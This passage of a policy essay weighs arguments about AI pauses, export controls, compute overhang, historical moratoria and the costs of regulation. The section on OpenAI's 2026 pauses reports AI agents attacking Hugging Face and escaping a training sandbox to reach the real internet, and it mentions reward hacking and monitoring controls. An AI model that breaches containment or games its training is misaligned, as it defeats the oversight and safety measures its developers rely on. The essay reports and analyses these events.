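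Critics predicted that the controls would push China to build its own chip industry. The Asia Society finds that they did speed up Chinese investment and workarounds, and may have cost American firms revenue that would have paid for research. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in October 2025 that his company's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero. Huawei, the leading Chinese supplier, has taken much of that business, though estimates of its 2025 output vary widely. Jeffrey Kessler, an American official, expected at most 200,000 AI chips, while the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000, many built from parts that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made earlier.

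Some of this would have happened anyway. China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the controls, and in 2025 the Chinese government discouraged companies from buying the weaker Nvidia chips that the US still allowed. The controls also cover chipmaking machines, and that part hinders the push for self-sufficiency. Without the most advanced machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds, Chinese factories waste more of their output and make slower chips. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* predicts that China will need many years to catch up.

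So the controls probably both slowed Chinese AI and helped Chinese chipmakers. The evidence that they slowed AI is better, because Chinese developers have described the chip shortage and had no obvious reason to invent it. Demand for Chinese chips clearly rose when demand for Nvidia's fell, but nobody knows how large the Chinese chip industry would be without the controls. Leakage looks well below 100% so far, because Chinese companies are still short of chips. It could rise, as the harm from the new OxyContin pill did, if Chinese factories improve faster than the chips that America withholds.

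*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), an expert comment on WiredGov, says that controls alone will largely fail to slow Chinese AI, partly because of smuggling. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese companies, wants the controls tightened and argues that this would keep democracies ahead in 2028. Both may be right, because well-enforced controls would have different effects from leaky ones. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) says that Washington could make a deal with China or enforce the controls strictly, but will more likely do something in between.

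The choice matters a lot for pacing, because Parrack's argument depends on the advantage in computing power that the controls protect. If China's computing power doubled while America's stayed the same, the leading American company would have 1.75 times as much as its Chinese rival. By the same square-root rule, a six-month lead under a 15% cap on research would then last about 17 months instead of five years.

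## Pauses that are partial, end suddenly or never end

A pause could do harm even if no rival took advantage of it. Some critics expect AI companies to rush ahead as soon as it ends. Others expect that nobody would dare to end it, or that politicians would pass a version without the parts that make it safe.

### How an overhang builds up

In 2023 the AI researcher Nora Belrose described the worry about ending a pause suddenly. A government might forbid companies to train anything more powerful than today's best models but let chipmakers keep improving their chips. By her figures, the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, so after ten years a dollar buys 16 times as much. If the government then lifts the ban all at once, companies can immediately train models with 16 times the computing power for the same money.

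Without the pause, developers would also have got chips 16 times better, but in small steps, with time to find out what went wrong at each one. Belrose thinks almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment comes from sudden jumps, because developers learn by correcting mistakes and a jump gives them fewer chances to do so. On her view, a pause backfires if the jump at the end adds more danger than the extra years of safety research removed.

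The size of the jump depends on the length of the pause. For a pause of *t* years, chips alone give a factor of 2^(*t*/2.5). Algorithms may improve too. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated that in computer vision the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every nine months. If that held for AI in general and continued through the pause, we could multiply the two effects:

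| Length of pause | Chips alone | Chips and algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 1.15 times | 1.8 times |
| Two years | 1.7 times | 11 times |
| Ten years | 16 times | about 165,000 times |

The six-month pause that an open letter requested in 2023 would have built up very little. The last figure in the table is an extreme case, because researchers test new algorithms by training models, and a pause would stop them from testing at full scale. But a lot of algorithmic progress comes from small experiments that a ban on large training runs would still allow, so the true figure for a long pause is probably between the two columns.

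Belrose's calculation also assumes that chips improve as fast during the pause as before it. AI companies now pay for much of the chip industry's growth. If they couldn't train larger models, they might buy fewer chips, leaving chipmakers less to invest. Or they might keep buying chips to serve their existing models to more customers, and then the assumption would hold.

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power behind the leading training runs was growing four- to fivefold a year, mainly because companies were spending more. At fourfold a year, 16-fold growth takes two years. Counting chips alone, then, the jump at the end of a ten-year pause would make up for only about two years of the delay. Companies that had saved money or built data centers during the pause could jump further.

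A government could also raise the limit gradually. If it let the computing power of training runs double every year after a ten-year pause, companies would start four doublings behind what they could afford. Chips would improve by another 0.4 of a doubling each year, so the gap would shrink by 0.6 of a doubling a year and close after six years and eight months. After a two-year pause, the gap would close in 16 months. Belrose doubts that politicians would stick to such a schedule, especially if countries outside the pause were catching up.

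She also observed that most pause proposals left hardware alone. That was true in 2023, but in March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed halting the construction of AI data centers, according to his Senate office's announcement, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. Under their proposal, fewer chips would accumulate in the United States, though chips would keep improving with each generation. Yudkowsky and Soares would restrict both computing infrastructure and research on algorithms, a ban that would leave the smallest overhang but be the hardest to enforce.

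### Safety research without new models

Belrose's other main objection is that during a pause, researchers could only work with models "no more powerful than GPT-4", OpenAI's best when she wrote. She argues that they make AI safer by testing ideas on real systems and correcting what fails. As evidence, she cites the period before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, when the field had nothing like a general intelligence to study. Researchers wrote theory and ran toy experiments, and she thinks most of the results were useless or misleading.

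Amodei agrees with her about 2023, but he thinks today's models give researchers plenty to work on and would remain available during a pause on training new ones. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Misaligned incentives in pause scenarios* similarly replies that a pause would stop a handful of companies with huge numbers of chips, while everyone else went on using and studying existing AI.

Belrose could answer that findings about today's models may not apply to their successors. But that would be an objection to a pause at any date, since researchers will never have the next model when a pause starts. The objection has force only once they have learned most of what they can from current models, and the events of summer 2026 suggest that they are far from that point.

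Some of her premises have held up better than others. Chips have improved at roughly the rate she assumed. Epoch AI later estimated that rate at about 30% a year, which means doubling every 2.6 years. She was also right to doubt that governments would quickly agree on an international pause, and there still isn't one.

Her optimism about alignment has held up less well. She found it hard to see how GPT-4 could be much more aligned than it was, and she thought it almost impossible for an AI to trick its own training, because training adjusts the model's internals directly. Three years later OpenAI was worried about reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing what its developers intended. Direct access to the internals doesn't prevent this, because training itself rewards the cheating.

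She also expected AI to improve gradually unless a pause interfered. But OpenAI said in August 2026 that the capabilities of frontier models were "rapidly accelerating", and AI systems now do a growing part of the work on their successors. If a sudden jump can happen without a pause, an overhang is a weaker reason not to pause. *Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, a 2026 defense of pausing, goes further, arguing that the speedup from taking humans out of AI research will dwarf any overhang.

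### The pause that Congress might pass

The size of an overhang depends on what a pause covers and how it ends, and legislators would decide both. In his 2026 essay *Press Play To Continue*, the policy writer Anton Leicht predicts that they would decide badly. He argues to people who care above all about preventing a catastrophe that campaigning for a pause will make one more likely.

He begins by arguing that AI development is going better than anyone could reasonably have hoped. There is little overhang today, because each breakthrough has come roughly as soon as the chips made it possible. Several private companies share the lead, and democracies control most of the supply chain. He thinks a pause would put all of this at risk, and he would rather keep things as they are.

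He then asks who would vote for a pause. Josh Hawley, a populist Republican, was sympathetic to the Sanders bill, but moderate Democrats called it "idiocy" within hours. To pass, a bill would need support from people who worry about jobs, wealth or the environment, and nearly all of these groups have bigger lobbies than people who worry about extinction. Those who fear extinction would therefore lose the provisions they need most in the bargaining, such as limits on what companies do internally.

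Above all, they would lose the treaty. Negotiating one takes years, but Congress could pass an American moratorium before the next election and promise to deal with other countries later. Leicht expects chips, money and researchers to move abroad in the meantime, where American voters have no influence. Even one country that refused to join could become the new center of AI development.

Leicht makes a perversity objection to the campaign as well as to the policy. He accepts that an enforceable treaty isn't impossible, but he claims that asking for one will produce something else.

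*Contra Leicht on AI pauses* replies that Leicht is imagining a movement strong enough to get a pause through Congress but too weak to influence its terms. It predicts that America's national security establishment would resist a unilateral halt, so the president would veto it or negotiate an international one. Leicht's alternative is to require transparency, build up independent auditing, and then fix the problems auditors find. The paper objects that if auditors find that only a global pause would be safe enough, the world will have spent years not preparing for one.

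Leicht answered that this story also requires the security establishment to have a peculiar amount of power. It would have to be unable or unwilling to block a popular bill, yet able to delay it for months or years while diplomats negotiated. He added that the kind of influence he fears isn't so strange, because a small group can easily help make an idea popular without being able to attach a condition as demanding as a treaty.

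The politics has changed since he wrote. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reported in August that possible Democratic candidates for president were avoiding the idea of pausing AI, but that midterm candidates in both parties had been quicker to support a pause on data centers. Mike Rogers, the Republican nominee for the Senate in Michigan, wanted a one-year moratorium. A Fox News poll found that 70% of voters opposed having an AI data center built in their community. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, has called for a national moratorium, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*.

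So Leicht underestimated how far the idea would spread beyond the fringes, but he seems to have been right about people's reasons. Brookings finds that people mostly object to the environmental impact, the cost and having a data center nearby. Addressing those complaints doesn't require a treaty with China, and moving the data center to another country would address all of them.

A moratorium of this kind might not do as much harm as he fears. *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI*, by a writer who shares Sanders's safety concerns, predicts that a temporary one would hardly slow AI. The writer worries mainly about a backlash against more important regulation. If the prediction is right, the measure is closer to futile than perverse, because a moratorium that barely restricts the industry gives companies little reason to leave.

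### A pause that nobody ends

Matthew Barnett, another critic from 2023, feared that a pause would last too long. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would adopt legal restrictions on advanced AI that had no fixed end date and delayed it by more than ten years. Governments might ban advanced AI outright, repeatedly extend a temporary measure, or write safety rules so strict that nobody could meet them.

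He had two reasons to expect extensions. First, if ending a pause requires proof that AI is safe, nobody may be able to provide it, because an AI could hide its intentions even under close inspection. Second, the overhang grows every year, so ending the pause becomes more frightening the longer it lasts.

A long pause would also get harder to enforce over time. In 2023 about $1 million bought 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, which Barnett thought might eventually be enough to train an AI as capable as a human. As chips and algorithms improved, more people would be able to afford to train one. Even if an international ban made chips ten times as expensive, ordinary progress could bring the price back down within about a decade. Barnett concluded that a pause of more than a few decades would probably require a worldwide police state, though he was unsure. Belrose also fears a police state, so she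 opposes a global pause even if it could work.

The argument is much stronger against a 50-year pause than against a two-year one. Like Belrose's argument, it also assumes that chips keep improving during the ban. A treaty limiting chip production would need inspectors in a few very large factories, at least as long as advanced chips are so hard to make. A pause that depends on several rivals holding back may well end too early, when one of them loses patience.

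Still, advocates don't always set an end date for a pause. The Sanders moratorium would continue until Congress enacted a set of other laws, according to Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*. Congress often fails to pass laws, so the pause could last indefinitely. A pause that expires unless legislators vote to renew it would be safer.

Local moratoria on data centers provide some evidence of how pauses end. *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*, by the law firm WilmerHale, says that many places repeal them or let them lapse once permanent rules on matters such as noise and water are ready. But Groton, Connecticut, went from a pause to a permanent ban, though the ban was narrower. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Temporary Pause on New Data Center Developments (Moratoriums)* reports that the town first halted data centers of more than 5,000 square feet for a year, and later banned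 those of more than 12,500.

### What happened after earlier moratoria

Scientists and governments have halted dangerous work before, and the results don't all point the same way.

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They worried about giving bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and about inserting genes from animal viruses. Other genetic research continued, and as far as anyone knows scientists respected the request. In February 1975 about 140 of them met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. The US government issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

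The field then grew quickly, and by 1978 scientists had made human insulin in bacteria. But the technique was only about two years old when Berg wrote his letter, so the field would have grown quickly anyway. Seven months was also too short for much of a backlog to build up. The episode does show that a pause can end on time when the people who called it have planned what comes next.

In January 2012 a group of influenza researchers announced a 60-day halt to experiments that made bird flu spread more easily between mammals. The halt lasted a year. In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for gain-of-function research expected to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. The funding halt initially affected 21 projects, but officials later let about half of them continue. Work funded privately or by other governments also continued.

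That pause ended after three years, in December 2017, when the government introduced a system for reviewing such projects one by one. No surge of projects followed. The review panel considered only a handful in its first few years, perhaps because few laboratories had ever wanted to do these experiments and the reviews discouraged others. In May 2025 President Trump suspended funding for dangerous gain-of-function research again.

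Nuclear testing is the best historical evidence for Belrose's argument. By early November 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had all stopped testing. Their laboratories kept designing weapons, and France, which had not joined the pause, exploded its first bomb in 1960. On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed testing with almost no warning, and within two months it set off the largest bomb in history. Nuclear powers carried out 178 tests in 1962, more than in any other year and about 50% more than in 1958. A crisis over Berlin also gave both sides a reason to test, so the backlog of designs from the pause was not the only cause.

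Barnett lists this moratorium among those that governments later made permanent, but it had collapsed before they signed a treaty in 1963. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, and the three countries have obeyed it ever since. They moved their tests underground and carried out hundreds more. France went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. So a partial ban has lasted more than 60 years without a world government, although it did far more to stop fallout than to stop weapons development.

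Germany's nuclear power stations fit Barnett's argument better. In March 2011, days after the Fukushima accident in Japan, the German government ordered the seven oldest reactors to shut down for three months. They never restarted, and neither did an eighth that was already out of service. Nine others kept running, but parliament voted that summer to close them in stages, and the last three shut in April 2023. The temporary shutdown doesn't fully explain the closures, though, because Germany had already passed a law to abandon nuclear power in 2002 and had extended the reactors' lives only a few months before the accident.

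The clear surge came after a pause in which rivals kept preparing until one of them ended it without warning. AI companies also compete, and during a pause they would have every reason to keep designing models they weren't yet allowed to train. That makes an agreed schedule for ending a pause more important in AI than it was in biology.

### OpenAI's two pauses

In 2026 OpenAI twice halted part of its research. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes the first halt. After the attack on Hugging Face, the company stopped its frontier models from running in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In this stage of training, a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success.

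OpenAI continued smaller training runs, using them to check its safeguards and collect evidence about how the models behaved. Its largest planned run stayed on hold after the two weeks, as did many other jobs involving Astra, an upcoming model that it thought might be dangerously good at hacking. The company moved safety and alignment research to the new, more secure systems first. It reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models.

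The second pause came a month later. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported that on 20 September an AI agent practicing web searches on a stored copy of the internet found a gap in the filtering, reached the real internet and used a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and later paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had closed the gap and tested the system again. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, points out that the security upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack had not been enough.

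During this pause OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which says that companies should have to document why a frontier reinforcement learning run is safe before continuing it. OpenAI also delayed the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorized behavior.

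The halt ended on 1 October. OpenAI's November account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, says that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that the company's strongest models constantly test the barriers. A central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

These episodes show that a leading company can stop, fix specific faults and restart. They also show that a couple of weeks may not be enough, since the second escape came soon after the first repairs. The September halt gives some support to Belrose's argument, because it stopped evaluations as well as training, and researchers rely partly on evaluations to learn whether a model is safe.

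We can't learn much about overhang from these pauses, because at Belrose's rate chips improve by about 1% in two weeks. We also can't learn whether customers and researchers would leave during a longer pause, or whether a government would be willing to end one. OpenAI chose the conditions for restarting and judged for itself whether it had met them. Competitors were close behind, so it had strong reasons not to wait too long.

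### Bostrom's case for a short, late pause

A company or government that can pause only briefly has to choose when to do it. Bostrom modeled that choice mathematically to find the launch date for superintelligence that would give people now alive the most years of life.

The simplest version has four inputs. One is the death rate before launch, *m*₀, which he sets at 1 in 40 a year because people have about 40 years left on average. After a successful launch the rate, *m*₁, falls to 1 in 1,400, roughly that of a healthy 20-year-old. The others are the chance that a launch today would kill everyone, *p*₀, and the share of the remaining risk that safety research removes each year, *g*. With *r* = −ln(1 − *g*), the best delay in years is:

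*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If the part in square brackets is 1 or less, the model recommends launching immediately. For a starting risk of 20%, the formula gives these delays:

| Risk removed each year | Best delay |
|---|---|
| 1% | None |
| 10% | 8 months |
| 30% | 3.2 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years |

Each year of waiting leads to the deaths of about 2.5% of the population, so waiting is worthwhile only while research cuts the risk by roughly 2 percentage points a year or more. Long delays make sense only when research moves at a middling speed, because slow research never cuts the risk that quickly and very fast research soon leaves too little risk to justify more waiting. Even then, launching when the model recommends is still very dangerous. In the 30% case, the chance of killing everyone is about 6% at launch.

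In a fuller version of the model, Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up once the finished system exists, because researchers can then study it and use it to help them. He expects very rapid progress for weeks or months and fast progress for about another year, then a slowdown as the easy problems run out. A pause is therefore most valuable after the system is ready but before its full release, and the best length is often between a few months and a few years. In some scenarios, the best policy in the model is to speed up development beforehand, to reach the period of fast safety progress sooner.

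The result depends heavily on leaving out future generations. Bostrom calculated in 2003 that if their lives count equally, a delay of more than 10 million years could be worth a one-percentage-point reduction in the risk of extinction. The result also depends on the assumed 1,400 years of life, which makes any risk below 97% acceptable in a simple choice between launching now and never launching. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

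The burst of safety progress is also an assumption. It is plausible, and Amodei's remark about bacteria lends it some support, but nobody has measured how fast research reduces the risk of a catastrophe at any stage. A late pause also requires that somebody can stop at the critical moment. Bostrom likes the idea of a leading company using its lead to take extra precautions, but he admits that such leads are now only a few months long, which is shorter than many of the pauses his model recommends.

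Some of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and got onto the internet during testing and training, before their release. In the model, however, catastrophe can happen only at launch, so researchers can safely study a finished system for as long as they like. If the most capable systems are already dangerous during testing and training, a pause that begins when they are finished may come too late.

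## Predicted damage to industry, innovation and competition

Most AI laws so far require companies to test their models, publish safety plans and report serious incidents to officials, rather than pause development. Opponents usually say that such laws will cost too much, discourage new products or protect the biggest firms from competition. These are jeopardy objections. Governments have issued enough rules since the 1970s for economists to compare similar predictions with what happened.

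### How cost forecasts have fared

*On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) compares regulating agencies' cost forecasts with later figures for 25 rules on pollution, workplace safety and traffic, most of them American. It counts a forecast as accurate if it came within 25% of the later figure. According to the summary, forecasts were too high for 12 rules and too low for 6, but in the detailed results that split is for the cost per unit of pollution removed. For total cost, forecasts were too high for 12 rules, about right for 5 and too low for 2, and the other 6 could not be judged.

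One reason is that companies find cheaper ways to comply than anyone foresaw. In 1974 the US workplace safety agency, OSHA, limited workers' exposure to vinyl chloride, a gas that factories turn into plastic. Its technical consultant expected this to cost $1 billion. The industry spent about a quarter of that, partly because a new process for stripping the gas out of the plastic came onto the market within a year. Officials expected a limit on the toxic chemical hexachlorobenzene in cattle to force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 animals, but the farmers changed their practices and destroyed three.

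A rule can also cost less than expected because it achieves less. OSHA's consultant predicted that three steel firms would spend $91 million to comply with a rule on fumes from coke ovens. The firms spent $5 to $7 million, largely because they didn't fully comply. If a rule removes half as much pollution as planned at the planned cost per ton, both the total cost and the benefit are half the forecast. Harrington and colleagues found that this explains much of why American federal agencies overestimated total costs. OSHA and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) overestimated the cost per unit six times and underestimated it six times.

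Forecasts can also be too high because agencies often estimate a rule's highest plausible cost. A figure that turns out too low could embarrass the agency or weaken the rule in court. Companies complain about underestimates but have no reason to complain about overestimates.

Substitutes for a banned product sometimes work less well than regulators expect. When the EPA banned the pesticide aldicarb, it correctly predicted which alternatives potato farmers would use but overestimated how well these would work. A plant virus spread, and the lost potatoes alone may have been worth more than $100 million. The agency had forecast $135 million for all crops, and potatoes accounted for only about 15% of aldicarb use. It later allowed the pesticide again in some places.

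Companies' forecasts tend to be less accurate than the agencies'. In 1994 the car industry said that California's standards for low-emission vehicles would add $788 to the cost of a car. The state's regulator predicted $114, and its 1998 survey found that the actual figure was $83.

All these comparisons cover direct costs, such as buying and running equipment. They leave out managers' time and the inventions that companies abandoned, which Harrington and colleagues consider virtually impossible to attribute to a single rule. The record is therefore good evidence against inflated estimates of compliance costs, but it provides little evidence on whether a rule will stifle innovation, which is the more common claim about AI.

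### Too high most of the time, but right on average

Regulators' cost forecasts can be too high most of the time without being biased, so frequent overestimates alone don't justify marking them down. *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (Simpson, 2011) explains why. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nine rules out of ten cost $50 million and the tenth costs $550 million, and nobody can tell in advance which one it will be. The average is $100 million. An agency that forecasts $100 million every time will be right on average but too high nine times out of ten.

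Averaging the ratio of forecast to actual cost can also mislead. In Simpson's example, a rule is equally likely to cost 50 or 150, and the agency forecasts 100. Its forecast is either twice the actual cost or two-thirds of it, so the average ratio is 1.33 even though the forecast has no bias.

He then tested 18 rules for which he could find usable figures, and could not detect a bias. But the sample was small, and eight of the rules were Dutch while only one came from the EPA. He was more struck by how inaccurate the forecasts were. One was about a fifth of the later figure, and another was 11 times the later figure.

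The failure of earlier warnings about other laws may be a weak reason to dismiss warnings about AI laws. If regulation usually costs little but is occasionally ruinous, we should expect a long run of false predictions of ruin, and we could learn little from it about how bad the exception would be.

Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021) are also cautious in *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*. They gathered 28 published studies of 13 major EPA rules, but could compare forecast and actual total costs for only three rules. The EPA had probably overestimated the cost of rules on pulp mills and car paint, and was about right for the early years of a sulfur dioxide program. Costs per unit were probably lower than forecast for four rules and higher for at least two. They declined to say from so few cases whether the EPA generally overestimates or underestimates costs.

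They did find that companies usually complied in ways the agency hadn't expected. Carmakers, for example, reformulated their paint instead of buying expensive equipment to clean up the fumes. But regulators can also expect too much of a technology. When the EPA estimated the cost of putting renewable fuel in gasoline, it counted on cheap ethanol from grasses and farm waste, but producers never made much of it.

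### Two predictions of ruin

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) cooled most of the world's refrigerators and air conditioners until scientists warned that the chemicals were destroying the ozone layer. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to cut CFC production, and they later agreed to end it. In January 1990 DuPont, the largest producer, testified that speeding up the phase-out to finish in July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project, a campaign site that collects such warnings. *The High Cost Of Cool*, a report by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that opposes most regulation, predicted that the phase-out would cost $44.5 to $99.4 billion over ten years in American refrigeration and air conditioning alone.

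American companies stopped making CFCs for most uses at the end of 1995, and no such disruption followed. Most new American cars already had air conditioners that ran on HFC-134a, a substitute nobody knew how to produce commercially in 1986. Owners of older machines could keep using them, which spread the cost over many years. The EPA's web page *Benefits of the CFC Phaseout* reports that by 2000 owners had converted or replaced 45% of the large cooling units in buildings, and the more efficient equipment was saving them $480 million a year.

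However, *An industry perspective of the CFC phaseout*, a retrospective by a DuPont author, called the economic costs of the phase-out high. The saving on electricity covers only one kind of equipment, so we can't use it to check the think tank's total. The EPA's 1988 forecast was fairly accurate. Fraas and colleagues report that its higher estimate was close to what permits to use CFCs cost in 1990 and 1991, when consumption had fallen by about half.

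Sulfur dioxide is a similar case. In 1990 Congress limited how much of this gas, a cause of acid rain, American power plants could emit. A plant needed a permit for each ton, and it could buy permits from other plants or save its own for later. Some early industry estimates put the cost of cutting emissions at $1,500 a ton. Permits sold for $75 in 1997 and about $150 in early 1999.

People who favor regulation often quote these figures because they make the forecast look 10 or 20 times too high. Harrington and colleagues cite a fairer comparison, between a forecast price of $250 and an actual price of about $125. For total costs, the most relevant forecast when Congress passed the law was $450 million to $860 million a year in the first phase. Two later studies put the 1995 cost at $726 million and $832 million, both within that range.

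The total cost could match the forecast even though each ton of sulfur cost less to cut, because plants cut more than the law required and saved the spare permits. Some also bought expensive scrubbers, which wash sulfur out of the smoke. The law produced only part of the savings, because railroad deregulation had also made it cheaper to bring in low-sulfur coal from the West.

The predictions of ruin were wrong in both cases, but the rules cost roughly what the government had expected, at least at first. It also helped that both laws restricted a substance that officials could weigh, and let companies find the cheapest way to use or emit less of it. Harrington and colleagues found that agencies had overestimated the costs of seven of the eight rules that worked through prices or permits. A law on AI can't easily copy this design, because there is not yet a comparable way to measure the risk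 from a model.

### What the EU's data protection law did

The best-measured damage comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which governs how organizations handle personal data. It took effect on 25 May 2018, with fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue.

Most websites rely on outside vendors to place advertisements, count visitors or host videos, and these vendors often collect data about visitors. For *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) visited more than 27,000 popular sites throughout 2018 through a connection that made them appear to be in France. A week after the law took effect, the sites were using 15% fewer vendors, and the vendor market was 17% more concentrated.

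A market is more concentrated when a few firms have more of the business. Economists often measure this by squaring each firm's share and adding the results. A market split 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% among four firms scores 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30. If the shares became 49%, 29%, 15% and 7%, the score would rise by about 17%.

When sites dropped vendors, they tended to keep the large ones, especially Google's and Facebook's. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a large vendor may offer a better product or seem legally safer. The increase in market concentration didn't depend on whether a site asked its visitors for consent, so it seems to have come from the sites' own decisions.

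By the end of 2018, vendor use and concentration were both back to their old levels, except in advertising, where sites still used 6% fewer vendors and concentration was still 6.3% higher. But it's unclear whether the law's effect wore off, because vendor use had been growing for years and might have risen further without the law. Regulators also did little to enforce the law at first, issuing no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, and websites may have noticed that they could safely go back to using more vendors.

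Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps, and found that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect. They used an economic model of the market to estimate that the law reduced the benefit consumers get from apps by about a third in the long run.

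*The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?* (Kollnig and Binns, 2022) offers a different explanation. Google was removing outdated and low-quality apps at about the same time, in its first cleanup on that scale in ten years. On one day in late March 2018, almost two months before the law took effect, the store lost 116,654 apps. Apple's store, which had always removed old apps, had no comparable drop, although the law applied to it too. Less than 18% of the Google store's revenue came from Europe, so it seems less likely that a European law would drive out a third of all its apps.

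Janßen and colleagues considered changes in Google's policies and ruled them out because of their timing, but Kollnig and Binns think they overlooked Google's cleanup of its app store. The comparison with Apple seriously weakens the claim about existing apps. The fall in new apps is harder to attribute to Google, although it had also tightened its reviews and changed how its search ranked apps. Only Google's records could show how many apps it removed and how many developers left by choice. Kollnig and Binns accept that the law may have made some apps unviable.

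Other studies also find harm. Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, report that American investors became less likely to lead or solely fund investments in European startups. Johnson (2023), in *Economic research on privacy regulation*, reviewed the field and found that most studies document harm to firms. He also found some improvements in privacy, which are harder to value in money. The law's effects are hard to measure because it's difficult to find comparable companies that it didn't affect. CNIL (2025), the French regulator that enforces the law, makes the same point and doubts that anyone can reach precise figures. CNIL has an interest in taking this view, but independent researchers also hold it.

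So this law probably did some damage to innovation and competition, and objectors to AI laws can fairly cite it. The increase in concentration, which was real but mostly short-lived, is a better example for them to cite than the missing third of the apps.

### California's AI laws and the EU's

The fight over California's SB 1047 in 2024 produced many predictions. The bill would have covered AI models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, and hire outside auditors. The state's attorney general could have sued them if a violation led to a catastrophe.

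OpenAI wrote that the bill would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, warned that it would harm academic research and open-source AI models, which anyone can download and modify. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, so these predictions were never tested.

A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53. It requires frontier developers to report serious safety incidents to the state and protects employees who raise safety concerns. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law does not require audits or create special liability for catastrophes, and it caps fines at $1 million per violation. Even so, Collin McCune of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that it could squeeze out startups and entrench the biggest companies.

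There has been no exodus of AI companies from California since SB 53 took effect in January 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic still have their headquarters in San Francisco, and the biggest technology companies have been investing enormous sums in AI. But this doesn't prove that SB 1047's critics were wrong, because SB 53 leaves out the parts of that bill they disliked most. Their objections may even have been useful, since the legislature came back with a law that some critics could accept.

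In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year delay to the AI Act to protect Europe's competitiveness. The Act's rules for general-purpose AI models began to apply that August. Meta refused to sign the code of practice that explains how to comply with them, saying the EU's approach would hold back the development and release of frontier models in Europe. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code.

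The clearest examples of AI products reaching Europe late involve other laws. Meta delayed its AI assistant there in 2024 because of a dispute over personal data. Apple held back its AI features the same year and blamed an EU law on competition between digital platforms. Both products arrived in 2025. One could test Meta's prediction by recording how long each major model takes to reach Europe after its American release. If the average delay grew after August 2025, and didn't grow in other countries outside the United States, that would support the prediction.

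It's too early to judge most of the other predictions. The European Commission couldn't fine companies under the rules for general-purpose AI until August 2026. In the market that Johnson and colleagues studied, regulators imposed the first fines two and a half years after they gained the power to do so. On the same timetable, we wouldn't see how strict enforcement affects AI companies until about 2029. We also don't know how many startups these laws prevented, and a boom in AI investment could hide a substantial loss.

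California put its heaviest duties on large companies, which should spare startups the direct cost, but they could still lose customers. After the privacy law, websites dropped small vendors partly, it seems, because large ones looked safer. A bank choosing an AI model could likewise prefer a supplier with a big legal department, even if the law exempts the smaller one. Surveys of which models businesses use, before and after a law takes effect, could detect this.

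### Dean Ball's case against acting too early

Dean Ball was the lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and now works at a think tank, the Foundation for American Innovation. In a September 2025 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, he argued that the main danger in regulating AI early is that the first arrangements will be hard to undo. He holds this view even though he puts the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80 to 90% and takes the threat of AI-designed bioweapons seriously.

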